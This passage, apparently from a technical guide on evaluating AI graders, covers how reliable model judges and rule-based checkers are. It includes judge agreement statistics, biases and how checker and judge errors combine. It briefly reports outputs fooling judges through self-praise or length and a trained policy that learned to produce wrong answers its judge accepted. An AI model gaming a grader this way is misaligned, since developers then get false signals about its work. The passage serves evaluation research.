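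Some of the disagreement between the judge and the experts may come from the experts' mistakes. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in law and finance, had two experts and several model judges grade the same responses to 101 tasks. The experts' κ with each other was 0.589, and the judges' average κ with the two experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A κ of 0.58 on professional criteria may therefore be about as good as a single expert's, though *PRBench* and ProfBench contain different tasks. Non-experts are a poor substitute for experts. On the 367 criteria, their κ with the experts was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini.

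Agreement between model judges isn't evidence that they are accurate. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other more than the annotators did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score.

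That conclusion is right in general, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The annotators almost always agreed, and their alpha was low because nearly all their scores were alike. When human scores vary this little, even an excellent judge's scores can't correlate strongly with them. A better test would use reference scores with more variation and little noise. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. With a reference like that, a developer can attribute most of the remaining disagreement to the judge.

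### Testing sensitivity to length, style and order

A judge may also respond to features unrelated to the criteria. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), lists known biases towards longer answers, a model's own writing and answers in a certain position. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that a response can fool a judge by praising itself, for example by introducing its advice as "the most relevant".

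To test whether an irrelevant feature affects the judge's verdicts, the developer changes only that feature and has the judge grade both versions. Suppose the judge accepts 20 of 100 unsound reports. The developer makes each report longer without fixing the fault, and an expert confirms that the fault remains. If the judge now accepts 32, the added length has raised the FPR by 12 points. The developer should also regrade the original 100, because a judge whose verdicts vary might accept 23 the second time. Sound reports need the same test, because a judge that prefers long reports may reject good short ones.

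To check whether order affects the judge's decisions, the developer can shuffle the criteria in the prompt or, if the judge compares two outputs, swap their positions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli randomised the positions of two answers and told the judges to ignore position. All nine judges still favoured the answer in the first position.

### One overall score or many separate criteria

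Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a model to score open-ended answers:

- **Single rubric:** one request contains the whole rubric, and the judge returns one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge gives a yes or no on each required item in a separate request, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks a general rubric into weighted criteria, which the judge scores.
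- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for a prompt that works well on synthetic examples.

The researchers tested five model judges on four benchmarks that experts had graded. PERSUADE contains school essays, BioTAQ contains biology questions, TwistDNA contains attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. The researchers measured error as the average absolute difference between the judge's score and the experts' score, scaled so that benchmarks with different scoring ranges are comparable. An error of 0.12 means the judge was off by about 12% of the range on average.

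The main finding is that the single rubric worked best overall. Its error was 9 to 25 points lower than that of GPT-4.1 nano and the older Prometheus, but these weaker models also used a single rubric, so the reduction mostly comes from using a better model. Comparing methods with the same judge is more informative.

| Benchmark | Judge | Single rubric | List of items | Criteria decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
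| BioTAQ | GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | – |
| BioTAQ | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | – |
| BioTAQ | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | – |
| TwistDNA | GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | – |
| PERSUADE | GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | – | 0.136 |
| HarmBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | – | 0.235 |

Splitting the judgment made little difference on the essays and more than doubled the error on HarmBench. On BioTAQ, it helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones, although most of these differences are within the margin of error for 48 questions. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one request.

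The argument for splitting a grade into separate criteria is that narrow questions are easier to verify and many verdicts give a policy more detailed feedback than one score. Rezaei and colleagues train policies on rubrics written by people, with an average of 18 criteria for each expert-level task. Their policies did better than one trained on a single overall score from a judge. But their method also adds new criteria during training, so the gain may not come from splitting. Splitting also lets the developer of a hybrid grader send only the criteria with definite answers to the checker.

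These results don't settle the question. In the RAND study, a model wrote the criteria for the essays and HarmBench, so a bad result may reflect bad criteria. The error measure also doesn't distinguish generous judges from strict ones. A developer could compare the methods by having experts label the policy's outputs, both as a whole and on each criterion. The same judge would then grade those outputs three ways: with one overall verdict, with all the criteria in one request, and with one request per criterion. The best method has the lowest FPR and FNR on the final accept-or-reject decision. I expect which method that is to depend on the size of the judge, which matters because developers often use small judges in training to save money.

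### How errors on single criteria add up

Suppose an output must pass all ten criteria in a rubric, the judge has a 5% FPR and a 5% FNR on each, and its errors are independent.

If an output meets all ten criteria, the grader accepts it only if the judge gets every verdict right. The probability of this is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the grader wrongly rejects the output 40.1% of the time. If an output fails exactly one criterion, the grader accepts it only if the judge misses that failure and gets the other nine verdicts right. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 3.2%.

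A judge with equal error rates on each criterion becomes a very strict grader when the pass mark is ten out of ten. The developer could lower the pass mark to nine, but the grader would then be too lenient.

| Rule | Meets all ten, wrongly rejected | Fails exactly one, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass | 40.1% | 3.2% |
| At least nine must pass | 8.6% | 64.5% |

Under an all-must-pass rule, longer rubrics cause more perfect outputs to be rejected. With 18 criteria, the rule rejects 60% of them. To keep that figure at 5% with ten criteria, the judge's false negative rate on each criterion would have to be about 0.5%.

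The share of criteria met is more forgiving as a training reward. In the ten-criterion example, the output that meets all ten has about a 70% chance of scoring higher than the one that fails one. The two tie 23% of the time, and the worse output scores higher 7% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that misreads an output may get several criteria wrong at once. This would lower the 40.1%, because the same number of errors would fall on fewer outputs. The developer should therefore measure the final verdict's error rate against expert labels instead of calculating it from the error rates on single criteria.

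### Why adding judges helps less than expected

If three judges each have an FPR of 20% and their errors are independent, a majority vote has an FPR of 10.4%. If they all make the same errors, it stays at 20%. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ between any two judges' errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which is *k* divided by the design effect from the section on sampling.

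Kohli measured the error correlation φ among nine judges from seven model families. The judges answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average φ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

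Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a φ of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46.

These were classification questions, and φ might be lower for rubric grading. Some questions were ambiguous, so the majority view may not always be right. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain this, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

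If φ is also 0.39 for the three judges with a 20% FPR each, the majority vote's FPR is about 17% under the beta-binomial, a simple model in which some outputs are more likely than others to fool any judge. The vote lowers the FPR by only about 3 percentage points and costs three times as much as a single judge.

Model judges can also all read an unclear rubric the same way. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On ten of them, everyone gave similar scores. On the other five, the examiners split two to one, and none of the models reproduced the minority's scores. A panel of three strong models had an alpha of 0.77, and the examiners had 0.36. A developer who saw only the models' scores could not tell that the rubric allowed two readings.

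A panel is still useful for finding doubtful cases. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. It makes sense to send the disagreements to experts, along with a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, since 9.1% of those were wrong.

### Revising a judge without raising its false positive rate

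*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that gives two verdicts on agents that operate a web browser. The *process* verdict covers how well the agent carried out the steps, without penalising obstacles outside the agent's control. The *outcome* verdict covers whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page passes on process and fails on outcome.

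In-house experts labelled both verdicts on 140 attempts, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase did the same for another 106. The Browserbase annotators first worked without seeing the judge's verdicts, then saw them and could change their labels.

| Labels | Outcome κ | Outcome FPR | Outcome FNR | Process κ | Process FPR | Process FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.59 | 4% | 24% |
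| Browserbase, before seeing verdicts | 0.39 | 5% | 62% | 0.43 | 23% | 32% |
| Browserbase, after seeing verdicts | 0.63 | 4% | 35% | 0.50 | 25% | 9% |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this depends on labels people gave after seeing the judge's verdicts. Before they saw the verdicts, the annotators' κ with each other was 0.57, well above the judge's 0.39. Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 went from success to failure, matching the judge's verdicts. Some of these changes corrected real mistakes, such as one annotator missing a cheaper car that was visible in the search results. But the counts don't show how many annotators were simply persuaded. Another expert could settle this by reviewing the changed cases without seeing the judge's verdicts.

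The judge's low FPR on outcomes came partly from a common trade-off that raised its FNR. When the team upgraded the model in an existing judge, WebVoyager, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, its outcome FPR on the in-house set fell from 45% to 10%, but its FNR rose from 24% to 44%.

The team also let an AI research agent revise the judge's prompts and code to raise κ on the 140 in-house attempts. The agent had to undo any change that raised the FPR, because otherwise it could have raised κ by accepting more bad work along with more good work. It started from the best version a human expert had written, kept four changes and undid six, including four because of false positives.

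The rule is sensible, but the sample was too small to apply it reliably. The agent undid three changes because the process FPR had reached 5.9% or 8.8%. The published rates imply that the set had only 34 process failures, so these figures correspond to 2 and 3 false positives. With 2 false positives out of 34, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 20%.

Random variation between runs also affected the decisions. With identical prompts, the outcome κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent undid one change because κ had fallen, then reran the judge without changes and found that the earlier high score had been lucky. It then restored the change and kept it.

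A developer using this method should run the old and new versions several times on the same outputs and compare the averages. The outputs should include a few hundred bad ones, so that a single false positive can't decide the result. Like a repaired checker, the final version also needs to be tested on fresh outputs.

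## Measuring checker and judge together

A developer who knows the checker's error rates and the judge's error rates still doesn't know the error rates of the two combined.

### Error rates of a gate and a fallback

A gate accepts an unsound report only if both components wrongly accept it, and it rejects a sound report if either component wrongly rejects it. A fallback accepts an unsound report if either component wrongly accepts it, and it rejects a sound report only if both wrongly reject it. If the components err independently, the combined rates are as follows, where C is the checker and J is the judge.

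| | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | FPR_C·FPR_J | FNR_C + FNR_J − FNR_C·FNR_J |
| Fallback | FPR_C + FPR_J − FPR_C·FPR_J | FNR_C·FNR_J |

As in the Hui–Walter method, the checker's and judge's errors have to be independent among unsound reports and among sound reports separately. Their verdicts will still be correlated across all 1,000 reports, because both accept sound reports more often than unsound ones.

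In the running example, the components accept more of the same unsound reports than independence predicts (90 instead of 36), so the gate's FPR is 15% instead of 6%. Pamela Vacek studied this kind of dependence between diagnostic tests in 1985, and the usual way to represent it is with one covariance for each class:

cov_u = (share of unsound reports that both accept) − FPR_C·FPR_J

cov_s = (share of sound reports that both reject) − FNR_C·FNR_J.

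The corrected formulas are

Gate: FPR = FPR_C·FPR_J + cov_u, and FNR = FNR_C + FNR_J − FNR_C·FNR_J − cov_s

Fallback: FPR = FPR_C + FPR_J − FPR_C·FPR_J − cov_u, and FNR = FNR_C·FNR_J + cov_s.

Shared mistakes on unsound work therefore hurt a gate and help a fallback, while shared mistakes on sound work do the opposite. In the running example, cov_u is 0.15 − 0.06, or 0.09. The two components jointly reject 2 of the 400 sound reports, the number independence predicts, so cov_s is 0.

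| | Gate, if independent | Gate, actual | Fallback, if independent | Fallback, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 6% | 15% | 44% | 35% |
| FNR | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.795 | 0.705 | 0.555 | 0.645 |

Without the covariances, the components' error rates give only a range for the hybrid's error rates. With FPRs of 30% and 20%, the gate's FPR could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and the fallback's anywhere from 30% to 50%. To narrow these ranges, the developer needs expert labels on outputs that both components have graded. The stratified sample of 348 labels described earlier is enough to reject independence. The estimate of the gate's FPR from that sample is 15.1%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 19%.

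The next table gives each grader's false discovery rate at three base rates, assuming that the FPRs and FNRs stay the same.

| Share of reports that are sound | Checker | Judge | Gate | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 61.2% | 76.0% |

If only 100 of 1,000 reports are sound, the gate accepts about 86 of them and about 135 of the 900 unsound ones, so about 61% of the reports it accepts are unsound. A developer who assumed independence would have predicted 39%.

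### Why the gate is barely better than the judge

The gate's J is 0.705 and the judge's is 0.70. The two differ only on the 48 reports that the judge accepts and the checker rejects, of which 30 are unsound and 18 are sound. Rejecting them lowers the FPR by 5 points (30/600) and raises the FNR by 4.5 points (18/400), so J rises by 0.005.

That gain is too small to be reliable. If the developer repeated the evaluation on another 1,000 reports from the same agent, the difference in J could easily fall between −0.02 and +0.03.

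The checker is useful on its own, with a J of 0.65, but the judge also rejects 390 of the 420 unsound reports that the checker rejects. The judge's FPR is 20% overall, 7% on the unsound reports that the checker rejects (30/420) and 50% on those that the checker accepts (90/180). In a gate, the judge's verdict only matters on reports that the checker accepts, so the 50% rate is the one that applies.

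The J of the gate plus the J of the fallback equals the J of the checker plus the J of the judge, whatever the covariances are. In the example, both sums are 1.35. So if a gate has a higher J than both of its components, a fallback built from the same components must have a lower J than both. The identity is also a quick way to check published figures for errors.

The checker and the judge can make the same mistakes without any direct link between them if some reports are hard for both. The experts earlier sorted the 600 unsound reports into 400 with an obvious fault, of which the judge accepts 20, and 200 with a subtle fault, of which it accepts 100. Suppose that all 180 unsound reports that the checker accepts have subtle faults. The checker then accepts 90% of the subtle group, and the judge accepts 50%. If they err independently within that group, both accept 45% of it, or 90 reports.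 This matches the observed number, so differences in difficulty could explain the whole covariance.

The developer can test this explanation by calculating the covariance separately for obvious and subtle faults. If the covariance disappears within each group, the components are failing on the same difficult work. If it remains, the developer should look for a shared cause, such as a faulty reference answer that both components use.

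A missing requirement can also make the checker and the judge err together. τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, compares the final state of a database with an expected state and checks the conversation against written requirements. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything, but it passed because the expected database state was also unchanged and the written requirements didn't mention the return.

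The covariance can also be negative. Suppose 300 of the 600 unsound reports have a wrong number and a sound method, and the other 300 have the right number and a bad method. A checker that looks only at the number accepts the 300 with a bad method. A judge that looks only at the method accepts the 300 with a wrong number. Each has an FPR of 50%, so the gate would have an FPR of 25% if their errors were independent, but its actual FPR is 0%. Components that look for different faults can make a much better gate than their separate error rates suggest.

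### Graders that divide the criteria

Many hybrid graders are designed so that the checker and the judge grade different criteria. For example, *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates tens of thousands of practice tasks for agents that share a workspace with a user. An AI agent assigns every requirement in a task to either a code check or a rubric item for a judge, and notes the evidence to examine and the item's weight.

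Zou and colleagues run a grader on a reference solution and on incomplete, malformed or untouched workspaces before they use it. These tests catch a grader that rejects the reference solution or rewards an agent that did nothing. They don't give an FPR or an FNR, because an untouched workspace is much easier to reject than a polished report with an unsupported claim.

The developer should first measure each component on its own criteria. Suppose the checker grades only the number and format, with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 7%, and the judge grades only the method and claims, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%. The grader accepts a report only if it passes both parts. If the components err independently, the grader's FNR is 1 − 0.93 × 0.90, or 16.3%. Its FPR depends on which parts the bad reports fail.

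| What is wrong | Checker accepts | Judge accepts | Grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number or format | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Only the method or claims | 93% | 20% | 18.6% |
| Both | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Something that no criterion covers | 93% | 90% | 83.7% |

If the unsound reports are spread evenly over the first three rows, the grader's FPR is 6.9%. If the agent learns to get every number right, all the remaining faults are in the method, and the FPR rises to 18.6% even though neither the checker nor the judge has changed.

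The last row is a specification error, and a few such reports can account for most of the FPR. If 10% of the unsound reports had a fault that no criterion covers and the rest stayed evenly spread, the FPR would more than double, to 14.6%.

### Removing one component at a time

The developer can find out what a component adds by removing it and measuring the error rates again on the same labelled outputs. The results for the gate in the running example are as follows.

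| Version | FPR | FNR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker and judge | 15% | 14.5% | 0.705 |
| Checker removed | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Judge removed | 30% | 5% | 0.65 |

The judge adds 0.055 to J and the checker adds 0.005. Each contribution depends on the other component. If their errors were independent, a checker with the same FPR and FNR would add 0.095.

This test requires no new labels, but it requires both verdicts on every labelled output. Many graders save money by skipping the judge when the checker's verdict settles the result. A gate can skip the judge when the checker rejects, and a fallback can skip it when the checker accepts. From the logs, the developer can then calculate how the combination and the checker perform, and therefore what the judge adds. The developer can't calculate how the judge would perform alone, or therefore what the checker adds. Running the judge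 on a random sample of the outputs it would normally skip solves this problem.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, compared a checker, a judge and the two combined on instructions that contain constraints. Code checks what they call hard constraints (length, format and keywords), and a model judges the soft ones (content and style). For each pair of responses in their benchmark, the grader has to pick the one that follows the instruction better. The table gives the percentage of correct picks when the worse response broke only hard constraints, when it broke only soft ones, and overall. The judge in this table is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

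| Grader | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Judge only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

The code and judge together are about as good as the code alone on hard constraints and the judge alone on soft ones. Overall performance drops by 9.5 points without the judge and by 20.7 without the code. Peng and colleagues found that the judge was especially poor at checking length and keywords, probably because language models count badly.

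All the scores are low, though. Picking at random would be right 50% of the time, so the benchmark presumably counts a tie as wrong. Code that only checks length, for example, can't separate two responses that differ only in style. Even on the pairs it should be able to decide, the code was right only about 60% of the time.

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't determine the FPR or the FNR. If a grader's errors on the two responses are independent, it accepts the better one and rejects the worse one with probability (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR). A score of 48% could therefore come from an FPR of 52% with no false negatives, an FNR of 52% with no false positives, or a combination of lower rates of both.

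Peng and colleagues then tested how removing parts of the grader affected its use as a training reward. They trained the same starting model with different versions of the grader and tested the resulting models on three instruction-following benchmarks.

| Reward during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
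| Judge for soft, nothing for hard | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, nothing for soft | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The table shows two ways of removing the code. If the judge takes over the hard constraints, the IFEval score falls by 2.8 points, which measures how much better code is than the judge at checking them. If nothing checks the hard constraints, the score falls by 8.3 points, which also includes the value of grading those constraints at all. A developer who reports a removal test should state which one they ran.

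Removing the judge looks far more damaging than removing the code, particularly on CFBench. This doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than the code, because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, and without the judge the reward didn't cover most of the constraints.

Peng and colleagues conclude that removing any component makes the trained model worse, which is true in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is on CFBench, where the model trained with no check on hard constraints scored 73.0, one point above the full method. The table gives a single score for each version, so a one-point difference in either direction could be noise.

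Their results also show that a benchmark of pairs can be a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training. When they replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, a model that doesn't reason at length before answering, accuracy on soft constraints fell only from 48.1 to 45.3. But in training, the same replacement lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. This may be because the judge had to assess all the soft constraints in a single request during training, which may be harder for a model that doesn't reason first.

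A removal test can also use human scores as the standard. In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) test phone agents that have to work out a user's preferences. They compared two graders with the average rating of four experts on 26 recorded attempts. The grader that combined rules with a judge had a lower average error than rules alone. This is evidence that the judge adds something, but the sample is small, and they didn't test the judge alone, which would have shown what the rules add.

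A grader can also have a small average error and still get final verdicts wrong. In *KnowU-Bench*, the score on some tasks is a weighted average of the rule and judge scores, and an attempt succeeds only if its score is above 0.99. With equal weights, a perfect attempt that gets 1 from the rules and 0.9 from the judge scores 0.95. The error is only 0.05, but the attempt counts as a failure. A developer who reports success rates should therefore also compare the final pass or fail with the experts' verdicts.

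### Measuring a fallback on the checker's rejections

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured a fallback for maths answers in which a judge reviews only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, as in TinyV. They collected 8,000 answers from four models and had GPT-4o label them. On the strongest model's answers, three common checkers all had a precision above 99%, but their recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset (an FNR of 22%).

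They evaluated the judges only on answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected, which is the right sample for a fallback. The combined error rates follow from it without any assumption about independence:

FNR of the fallback = FNR_C × (share of wrongly rejected outputs that the judge also rejects)

FPR of the fallback = FPR_C + (1 − FPR_C) × (share of rightly rejected outputs that the judge accepts).

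In the running example, the judge also rejects 2 of the 20 sound reports that the checker rejects, so the fallback's FNR is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. The judge accepts 30 of the 420 unsound reports that the checker rejects, so the fallback's FPR is 30% + 70% × 7.1%, or 35%.

The following table gives averages over the four datasets. Huang and colleagues report precision and recall, and the last column is an estimate that also uses another of their results. A random-guess baseline had a precision of 0.17, so roughly 17% of the rejected answers were correct.

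| Judge | Precision | Recall | Approximate FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model, no special training | 0.68 | 0.49 | 5% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 5% |
| The small model that Ma and colleagues trained | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2% |

The first judge accepts about half of the correct answers that the checker rejected, but about a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the whole hybrid still had a precision above 98%, and a recall about 3 points higher than the checker's. Precision stays high because the judge adds few answers compared with the number the checker has already accepted. A developer who looked only at the hybrid's precision would miss the judge's mistakes.

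GPT-4o's labels are probably good overall, since two people checked 1,000 of them and the average κ was 0.93. But that sample came from all the answers, whereas the table covers only those that the checker rejected. The rejected answers include the most unusual formats, so GPT-4o's labels may be less reliable on them.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with each grader. The policy trained with the checker alone averaged 55.0 on six maths tests, and adding the untuned judge as a fallback raised the average by 2.3 points to 57.3. On general science questions, where the checker's recall was only 47%, the fallback added 3.6 points. A larger gain makes sense there, because the fallback can only recover correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects, and low recall means there are more of them.

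The fine-tuned judge had higher precision and recall than the untuned one, but the policy trained with it scored only 55.6. During training, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that this judge accepted. Error rates on a fixed set of outputs therefore did not predict which judge would work better as a training reward.

### A gate with no observed false positives

Vaghasiya and colleagues audited four benchmarks of agents that use software tools. Three experts reviewed 496 recorded attempts and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%).

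| Benchmark | Main grading method | Attempts | Verdicts experts disagreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database checks and written requirements | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Programmatic checks | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge | 95 | 30.5% |

The benchmark that combines two methods has the lowest disagreement, but its tasks and agent also differ from those of the other three, so this is weak evidence for combining methods. The percentages count false positives and false negatives together. On τ²-Bench, 8 of the 11 errors were false negatives.

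They then built their own grader, Tool-Veritas. Programmatic checks inspect the final state of files, databases and calendars, and a judge assesses qualities such as communication only if the required checks pass. The grader is therefore a gate, although Vaghasiya and colleagues call the judge a "fallback". They ran six models on 70 tasks and compared the grader's 420 verdicts with experts' verdicts.

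| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Veritas accepts | 346 | 0 | 346 |
| Tool-Veritas rejects | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| All attempts | 365 | 55 | 420 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 401 of the 420 attempts, or 95.5%. A grader that accepted everything would agree on 365, or 86.9%, so the error rates are more informative than the agreement rate. The FNR is 19/365, or 5.2%, and the FPR is 0/55.

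With no false positives in 55 failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is 5.3%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 55 failures are not independent. All six models attempted the same 70 tasks, and 29 of the failures came from one weak model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its mistakes may be easier to catch than those of a strong agent. The other five models had 26 failures in total, which alone give an upper limit of about 11%.

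The counts also show that the judge rejected only 2 of the 348 attempts that passed the programmatic checks. If the experts also rejected those 2, the judge removed two false positives and lowered the FPR from 3.6% to 0%. If the experts accepted them, the judge added two false negatives and raised the FNR from 4.7% to 5.2%. The published totals don't show which happened. Either way, the 95.5% agreement is evidence about the programmatic checks and provides almost no evidence about the judge.

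### Why matching rankings don't validate a grader

Developers sometimes compare the checker with the judge instead of comparing either with experts. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLASHarness* for a benchmark of 600 computer tasks in which other agents give conflicting information. About 35% of the 3,284 scored criteria are code checks, and a judge decides the rest. Lai and colleagues ranked 15 models by their scores on the code checks and again by their scores on the judge's criteria. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90.

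This is good evidence that both sets of criteria separate strong models from weak ones. It doesn't show that either component's verdicts are right, because a ranking can be correct even when error rates are very high. The share of outputs that a grader accepts is its FPR plus its J times the share that are sound. A judge with an FPR of 60% and an FNR of 30% has a J of only 0.1. If 20% of one model's outputs are sound and 50% of another's are, this judge accepts 62% of the first model's outputs and 65% of the second's. With enough outputs, it ranks the two models correctly, even though it accepts 60% of the unsound outputs.

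The checker and the judge grade different criteria, so a strong model tends to do well on both. The ranking averages hundreds of criteria per model, so it doesn't show whether the components agree on any particular piece of work.

The components could even share a fault without changing the rankings. In *CLASHarness*, the code checks and the judge's criteria both come from the same recorded reference solution for each task. If an agent solves the task in another valid way, it may fail both. If this happens to all 15 models about equally often, every score is too low and the two rankings still match.

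Lai and colleagues tested the judge in two other ways. They took three votes on each criterion, which were unanimous 97.5% of the time, and they had other strong models regrade the work, with a κ of at least 0.90. Neither test shows that the verdicts are accurate. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human studies, and they used only the code checks for their main findings about why agents fail. Those findings are therefore unaffected by the judge's errors, though faults in the reference solutions could still affect them. Experts could measure both problems by labelling a random sample of verdicts from the code checks and another from the judge.

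## What published verifier benchmarks measure

Several research teams have published sets of outputs with known verdicts, which a developer can use to test a checker or a judge before collecting any expert labels. These benchmarks differ in what the grader has to decide, who set the correct verdicts, and how they score errors.

### Benchmarks that share a name

Two published verifier benchmarks are called *VerifyBench*. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tests whether a grader can tell if a response matches a reference answer. The one by Xuzhao Li and colleagues (2025) has about 1,000 questions each in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Its responses are long, and some contain subtle reasoning errors, so comparing final answers is not enough.

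Another two benchmarks are both called VerifierBench. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for a set of difficult answers with references, and *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a test of whether a model can write a checker. A claim that a grader "scores 90% on VerifierBench" is ambiguous without the name of the paper.

In two other benchmarks, a judge decides whether an output meets a single criterion. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses responses to instructions. RuVerBench, introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), uses research reports and coding sessions by AI agents. Two of the RuVerBench team also worked on *VERIF*.

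| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Who set the labels | Size | Share that should pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | Does the answer match the reference? | At least two people per item | 2,000 | 50% |
| VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | The same, for answers on which models disagreed | At least two people per item | 1,000 | 29% |
| VerifierBench (Liu and colleagues) | Does the answer match the reference? | People, after models removed easy cases | 2,817 | 39% |
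| RubricEval | Does the response meet one criterion? | Models, with a human check of 160 items | 3,486 | Unbalanced |
| RuVerBench, research | Does the report meet one criterion? | Two groups of people | 1,615 | 39% |
| RuVerBench, coding | Does the agent's session meet one criterion? | Two groups of people | 843 | 83% |
| VerifierBench (Yin and colleagues) | Is the solution valid? (A model writes the checker.) | Set when the team built each case, then audited | 4,993 cases for 222 tasks | 31% |

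### How to read an accuracy score

Interpreting an accuracy score requires knowing the share of good outputs. Yan and colleagues' standard benchmark set has one right and one wrong response to each of 1,000 questions. Because the two are equally common, accuracy is 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2, and Youden's J is 2 × accuracy − 1. GPT-4o's accuracy of 93.2% gives a J of 0.86, so its FPR and FNR add up to about 14%.

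Accuracy on the hard set is more difficult to interpret. The set has 291 correct and 709 wrong responses, so a grader that rejects everything scores 70.9%. GPT-4o scores 72.6%, which means 274 errors. If all of them were false negatives, it rejected 94% of the correct responses and its J is 0.06. If all of them were false positives, its J is 0.61.

The rule-based checker math-verify scores 76.0% on the hard set, higher than GPT-4o, but 26 points lower than GPT-4o on the standard set. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and most answers in the hard set are wrong, so this result is weak evidence that math-verify is better at difficult cases. The results table, where the top score is 87.9%, is a better source for that figure than the paper's text, which still gives 72.4%.

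Liu and colleagues publish F1 alongside accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and together with accuracy and the base rate it is enough to work out both error rates. If E is the share of all verdicts that are wrong, the share of responses that are correct and accepted is

F1 · E / (2(1 − F1)).

Subtracting this from the base rate gives the share that are false negatives, and the remaining errors are false positives.

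For example, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B have almost the same average accuracy, 57.9% and 59.1%, but their F1 scores are 42.1% and 56.4%. By this method, Qwen2.5-7B has an FNR of about 60% and an FPR of about 30%, while Qwen3-8B has an FNR of about 30% and an FPR of about 50%. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over four subject areas. Still, the two judges make very different mistakes despite their similar accuracy. Both are less accurate than a program that rejects everything, which would be right 61% of the time.

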